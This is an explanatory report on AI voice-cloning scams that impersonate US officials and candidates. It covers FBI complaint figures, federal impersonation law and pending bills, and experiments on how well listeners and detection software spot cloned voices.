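Three weeks before the 2026 midterm elections, the FBI also warned that scammers were targeting ordinary voters, using AI to convincingly imitate the voices, images and messages of candidates and campaigns (Markovic, 2026, *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data*). Some scammers collect donations that never reach a campaign. Others invite people to invest in a "pool" that supposedly pays out if the candidate wins, or tell them they are not registered to vote and link to a fake registration page that collects their personal details.

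Most of these schemes are older than the cloned voices. The FBI's *Scammers Exploit 2024 US General Election to Perpetrate Multiple Fraud Schemes* (2024) already described the false donations and the investment pool. Unlike the false Rubio, an impostor seeking donations needs to convince only a small share of a large number of strangers, who are unlikely to have a private number for the candidate.

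The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received nearly 61,000 complaints about people impersonating law enforcement or government officials between January 2025 and July 2026, with losses of more than $1.6 billion, according to the FBI's *Scammers Impersonating Law Enforcement and Government Officials in Fraud Schemes* (2026). These complaints mostly involve strangers, so the figures don't measure how common cases like those of Rubio and Wiles have become.

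But in most of the complaints, the scammer accused the victim of a crime, or of a connection to one, and threatened arrest or prison unless the victim paid. The scammers mainly use unsolicited phone calls. Another 6,833 complaints concerned missed jury duty or court dates, and 3,322 concerned a fraud aimed at particular professions, in which the caller might tell a doctor that their licence has expired. These callers usually need only the authority of an agency, whereas the Rubio impersonator relied on one man's name and approached people who had reason to deal with him. If all five of his known targets had complained to IC3, they would have made up less than one in 10,000 of the total, and they might have had no financial loss to report.

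The figures do show that the more common fraud is growing. According to Government Executive's *Scammers posing as federal officials drive complaints up* (2026), IC3 received about 17,300 complaints in 2024 and nearly 32,500 in 2025, while losses rose from around $405 million to $797 million. If the later total uses the same category, about 28,500 further complaints arrived in the first seven months of 2026, roughly 50% more per month than in 2025. The counts don't separate out cases that involved AI, so it is unclear how much of the growth is due to it.

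### The law against impersonating an official

Impersonating a federal official was a crime long before voice cloning. Section 912 of title 18 of the US Code applies to anyone who falsely pretends to be a federal officer or employee and either acts as one or uses the pretence to demand or obtain money, documents or anything else of value. It applies whether or not the impostor uses AI, and the maximum prison sentence is three years. The false Rubio's messages to foreign ministers probably count as acting as an official, and the false Wiles's request for a cash transfer seems to count as demanding money.

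The U.S. Congress' *AI Fraud Deterrence Act* (2025), a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Republican, would add the words "including with the use of artificial intelligence" to section 912. It would allow a fine of up to $1 million when an impostor uses AI. The maximum fine for an individual convicted of a federal felony is normally $250,000. The maximum prison sentence would stay at three years. The bill exempts satire and parody that carry a clear disclosure, and it also sets penalties for AI-assisted mail, wire and bank fraud and money laundering. Bigger fines might deter some impostors, but the authorities have not publicly identified anyone responsible for the Wiles or Rubio impersonations.

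The bill cites both cases in its findings, but it gets some details wrong or makes them too certain. It presents the breach of Wiles's phone and the use of AI to copy her voice as established facts, though the public evidence is less firm. It also dates the Rubio impersonation to July 2025 and refers to "calls" to all five targets, whereas the cable described an approach in mid-June and voicemails to at least two people.

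The two cases helped make the argument for the bill but did not inspire it, since an earlier bill with the same title, the U.S. Congress' *AI Fraud Deterrence Act* (2024), dates from November 2024. The 2025 bill went to the House Judiciary Committee on November 25, 2025, the day it was introduced, and BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, lists no later action.

A second proposal, the U.S. Congress' *AI Fraud Accountability Act* (2026), would cover imitations of anyone, including private citizens. It was introduced in the House on March 4, 2026, and has a Senate companion sponsored by Tim Sheehy, a Republican, and Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Democrat. According to PolicyRisk's *AI Fraud Accountability Act of 2026*, the Senate version would make it a crime to use a digital imitation of a person's voice or appearance to obtain money, documents or other valuables, punishable by up to three years in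 prison. It apparently would not cover an impostor who used only text messages, as Burnham's did. Neither proposal appears to have become law by early December 2026, and both will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on January 3, 2027.

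## Experiments on cloned voices: could the recipients have told?

Nobody outside the inquiries can listen to the fake Rubio or Wiles voices, so the best guide to how convincing they were is how volunteers react to other cloned voices. Researchers have asked volunteers whether two clips come from the same person and whether a voice is human or synthetic. A clone can pass one test and fail the other, for example by sounding human but not much like Rubio. A foreign minister who plays a voicemail left in Rubio's name is mostly judging whether the voice is Rubio's, and may not consider whether it is synthetic.

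### Does the clone sound like the same person?

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) put both questions to volunteers in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. Farid is the forensics specialist who commented on the Rubio case for the Post. The team used ElevenLabs, a commercial service, to clone the voices of 220 people living in the United States from only two recordings of each person.

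In the identity test, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips with different words and had to say whether the same person was speaking. Nobody told them that some voices might be artificial. The median listener answered "same" every time when both clips were real recordings of one person, and in 83% of trials when one clip was a clone. For two different people with similar voices the figure was 11%, so listeners weren't just answering "same" to everything.

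*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) used the voices of 100 American public figures, which makes it closer to the Rubio case. Its 1,290 listeners judged a clone and a real recording to be the same person in only 59% of responses, although the software was newer. But they also accepted two real recordings of the same person only 69% of the time when the clips came from separate interviews and podcasts, compared with 91% when both came from a single recording. The volunteers in Barrington's study recorded all their clips through the same web application, which probably made their voices easier to match.

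The most useful figure here is the gap of ten percentage points between a clone and a genuine recording made on another occasion, because a real voicemail that Rubio recorded in a car might also sound different from how he sounds on television. In both experiments, listeners heard the real voice just before the clip they had to compare with it, whereas the minister would have had to rely on memory.

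### Does it sound synthetic?

Barrington and her colleagues played single clips, half of them clones, to another 300 listeners and asked whether each voice was real or AI-generated. The listeners did only slightly better than chance.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found even less difference between clones and real voices. They cloned 40 speakers with ElevenLabs, using about four minutes of speech from each, and played single sentences to 50 British listeners. They removed breaths and background noise from both real and cloned clips, and regenerated clones with obvious flaws, as a careful impostor would. Listeners judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices to be human, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a second experiment that included some generic AI voices that were easier to spot, both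 figures rose by ten points or more.

In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) reused these clips with 172 listeners aged 18 to 30, who could play each one only once. The listeners classified 54% of the clips correctly, when guessing would have given 50%.

*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports the largest experiment, an online game in which 1,768 players made 35,532 judgements. The fakes came from 138 speech systems, some fairly old. Players spotted 71% of all fakes but only 61% of those from commercial services, which an impostor would be more likely to use. Müller works for Resemble AI, a company that provides such a service.

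| Study | Listeners | Fakes taken for real | Real voices taken for real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | 39% | 67% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones and real voices only | 50 | 58% | 62% |
| Lavan and colleagues, with generic AI voices added | 50 | 70% | 72% |
| Ivory and colleagues | 172 | 49% | 56% |
| Müller and Choong, commercial fakes | 1,768 | 39% | 64% |

If listeners could hear no difference, the last two columns would be equal. The gap ranges from 2 to 28 points and is widest in Barrington's study.

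Even by that study's figures, people are poor at detecting cloned voices by ear. Listeners would accept 39 of 100 cloned messages as real and reject 33 of 100 real ones. The false alarms are the bigger nuisance for anyone who receives few fakes. Suppose an official gets 1,000 voice messages, ten of them clones. He would catch six of the clones but also reject about 323 genuine messages, so fewer than 2% of the messages he rejected would be fake.

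A voice that sounds real is also only weak evidence that a message is genuine. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 50% chance that a message from an unfamiliar account is fake, and then the voice sounds real to him. Listeners like Barrington's accept 39 of every 100 clones and 67 of every 100 real voices, so 39 of the 106 messages they accept are fake. The minister should therefore lower his estimate only to about 37%.

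Müller and Choong conclude that people have come to distrust genuine speech. Players of the new game recognised only 64.1% of real recordings, down from 72.7% in a similar game in 2021, while accuracy on fakes hardly changed. The researchers may be right, but the results from Lavan and colleagues suggest another explanation. Their listeners called 81% of the real voices human when the only fakes were generic AI voices, but 62% of the same recordings when the fakes were clones. Better fakes make people doubt the real voices they hear in the same session, so the 2026 players may have been reacting to the fakes in the game rather than bringing a new distrust to it.

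### Does it help to listen closely?

The FBI advises people to listen closely to a caller's tone and choice of words. The experiments give little support to the advice about tone. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI voices but did not make the listeners better at telling these voices from real ones. In the online game, which revealed the right answer after every clip, accuracy rose from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% among people who had played more than fifteen. Some of that gain may come from weaker players giving up, and officials do not get such feedback on the voicemails they receive.

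Listeners' confidence is not much of a guide to whether they are right, either. Ivory and colleagues asked listeners how confident they were in each answer and measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 means not at all and 1 means perfectly. The score was 0.48 for voices and 0.59 for faces, which the same people also judged.

The studies also give conflicting evidence about what to listen for. Listeners in Ivory's study who said they had paid attention to breathing did slightly better, even though Lavan's team had edited the breaths out of those clips. In Barrington's study, the least accurate listeners relied most on breathing. Many listeners in that study also mentioned background noise, but it had no significant effect on accuracy, and the researchers advise ignoring it.

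Longer and more spontaneous speech may help listeners detect a cloned voice. In a small follow-up with 30 listeners, Barrington and colleagues found a median accuracy of 57% for scripted clips and 77% for unscripted ones. The unscripted clips also tended to be longer, so the follow-up could not separate the effects of length and spontaneity. The researchers suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking, for instance by asking open-ended questions. This might have helped someone on the phone with the Wiles impersonator, but it would not work with a voicemail.

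The FBI's advice about word choice remains largely untested because the researchers decided what the voices said. Lavan's speakers and clones read sentences about rainbows, and even Barrington's unscripted clones repeated the real person's answer to a question. Impostors have to choose their own words, and the one impersonating Wiles chose some poorly. The advice is therefore more useful for judging what a caller says than how the voice sounds.

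### Could software have told?

Automatic detectors can do much better than people, at least on audio like their training data. The detector that ran alongside the online game was right 94.5% of the time. But accuracy often falls sharply on recordings from other sources, and falls further on compressed audio, which messaging apps use to save data.

Abdullah, Khan and Malik (2026) tested seven detectors in *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection*. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate when a detector is set so that the share of fakes it misses equals the share of real recordings it wrongly flags. One detector, XLS-R-SLS, had an equal error rate of 0.24% on a standard laboratory collection and 7.46% on recordings from outside the laboratory. When the researchers compressed the outside recordings to 96 kilobits per second, the rate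 rose to 9.22%. At 12 kilobits per second, the lowest setting they tried, it reached 27.43%, so the detector would miss about 27 of 100 fakes and wrongly flag about 27 of 100 genuine messages.

Another detector, AASIST, had an error rate of 0.83% in the laboratory and 43% on the outside recordings before compression. Developers can recover some of the lost accuracy. The same researchers trained a new detector on both original and compressed versions of each clip. Its error rate averaged 12.77% under newer forms of compression based on neural networks, compared with 28.67% for existing detectors.

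Detectors also struggle with audio of public figures on social media. *ML-ITW* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gathered audio of 180 public figures from seven platforms in 14 languages. Eleven academic detectors had equal error rates of 40% to 50% on it, where 50% is no better than chance, according to *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a paper from a detection company. Commercial products do better. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), a test on fakes that circulated in 2024, the best of eight commercial audio detectors was right 89% of the time, though the commercial detectors were still less accurate than human forensic analysts.

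*Detection of cloned voices in realistic forensic voice comparison scenarios* also tested a commercial product, HIVE, on clones made from a WhatsApp recording, which is fairly close to what an investigator might receive. HIVE gave two of the four ElevenLabs clones a score of 0.12 or less for the likelihood of being fake, but it caught the other two and all four clones from another service. The sample is too small to estimate an error rate, but it shows that a recording with a low score can still be fake.

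Given these results, the State Department's statement that the Rubio impostor used AI is less certain than it sounds if the department relied on a single detector. The department only had to ask Rubio whether he had sent the voicemails to establish that they were fake, but it needed a technical analysis, a confession or some trace of the software to establish that software had produced the voice.

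### How the two cases differed

Except in Barrington's and Tang and Groh's identity tests, which asked only who was speaking, the researchers told participants that they might hear fakes. The recipients of the Rubio voicemails had no such prompt, unless they had heeded the FBI's May warning. Ivory and colleagues therefore warn that detection outside the laboratory may be substantially worse. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) varied the instructions and the labels describing where clips came from, and neither had a main effect on how well 47 listeners detected synthetic speech. But all of those listeners were already trying to detect it, so the experiment doesn't show how well people do when they aren't.

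Knowing the speaker probably helps listeners detect a clone. Lavan's listeners had never met the people they heard, and in 78% of Tang and Groh's judgements, the listener failed to pick the speaker's name from a list of four, even though all the speakers were public figures. By contrast, Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan (2025), in *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other. Strangers tended to rate the clones as more trustworthy, attractive and competent than the real recordings, while friends rated them lower or about the same. The listeners were judging character rather than trying to spot a fake, but their ratings suggest that friends notice something strangers miss.

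This difference matters more for Wiles. The impostor called people on her contact list, and many of them must have spoken to her before. A foreign minister might have met Rubio a few times, sometimes through an interpreter, and otherwise know him from television. The minister might also not be a native English speaker, but this may matter less than expected, since native speakers had no significant advantage in the online game.

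The experiments also removed most of the clues other than the voice. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) came closest to a real fraud by using the openings of scam calls about banks, taxes and prizes. Its 22 listeners classified only 37.5% of the clips correctly. But the AI voices were generic, and the human speakers read the same scripts, so a suspicious request could not help listeners tell the two apart.

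The phone number, the wording and the requests gave Wiles's contacts reasons for doubt that listeners in the experiments did not have. These clues and their knowledge of her voice probably made them harder to fool than the experiments suggest. The people who received the Rubio voicemails had fewer reasons for doubt, since the account looked official and no suspicious request is known. If the clone was as good as those from ElevenLabs in 2024, many listeners in their position would not have recognized it as fake from the sound alone.
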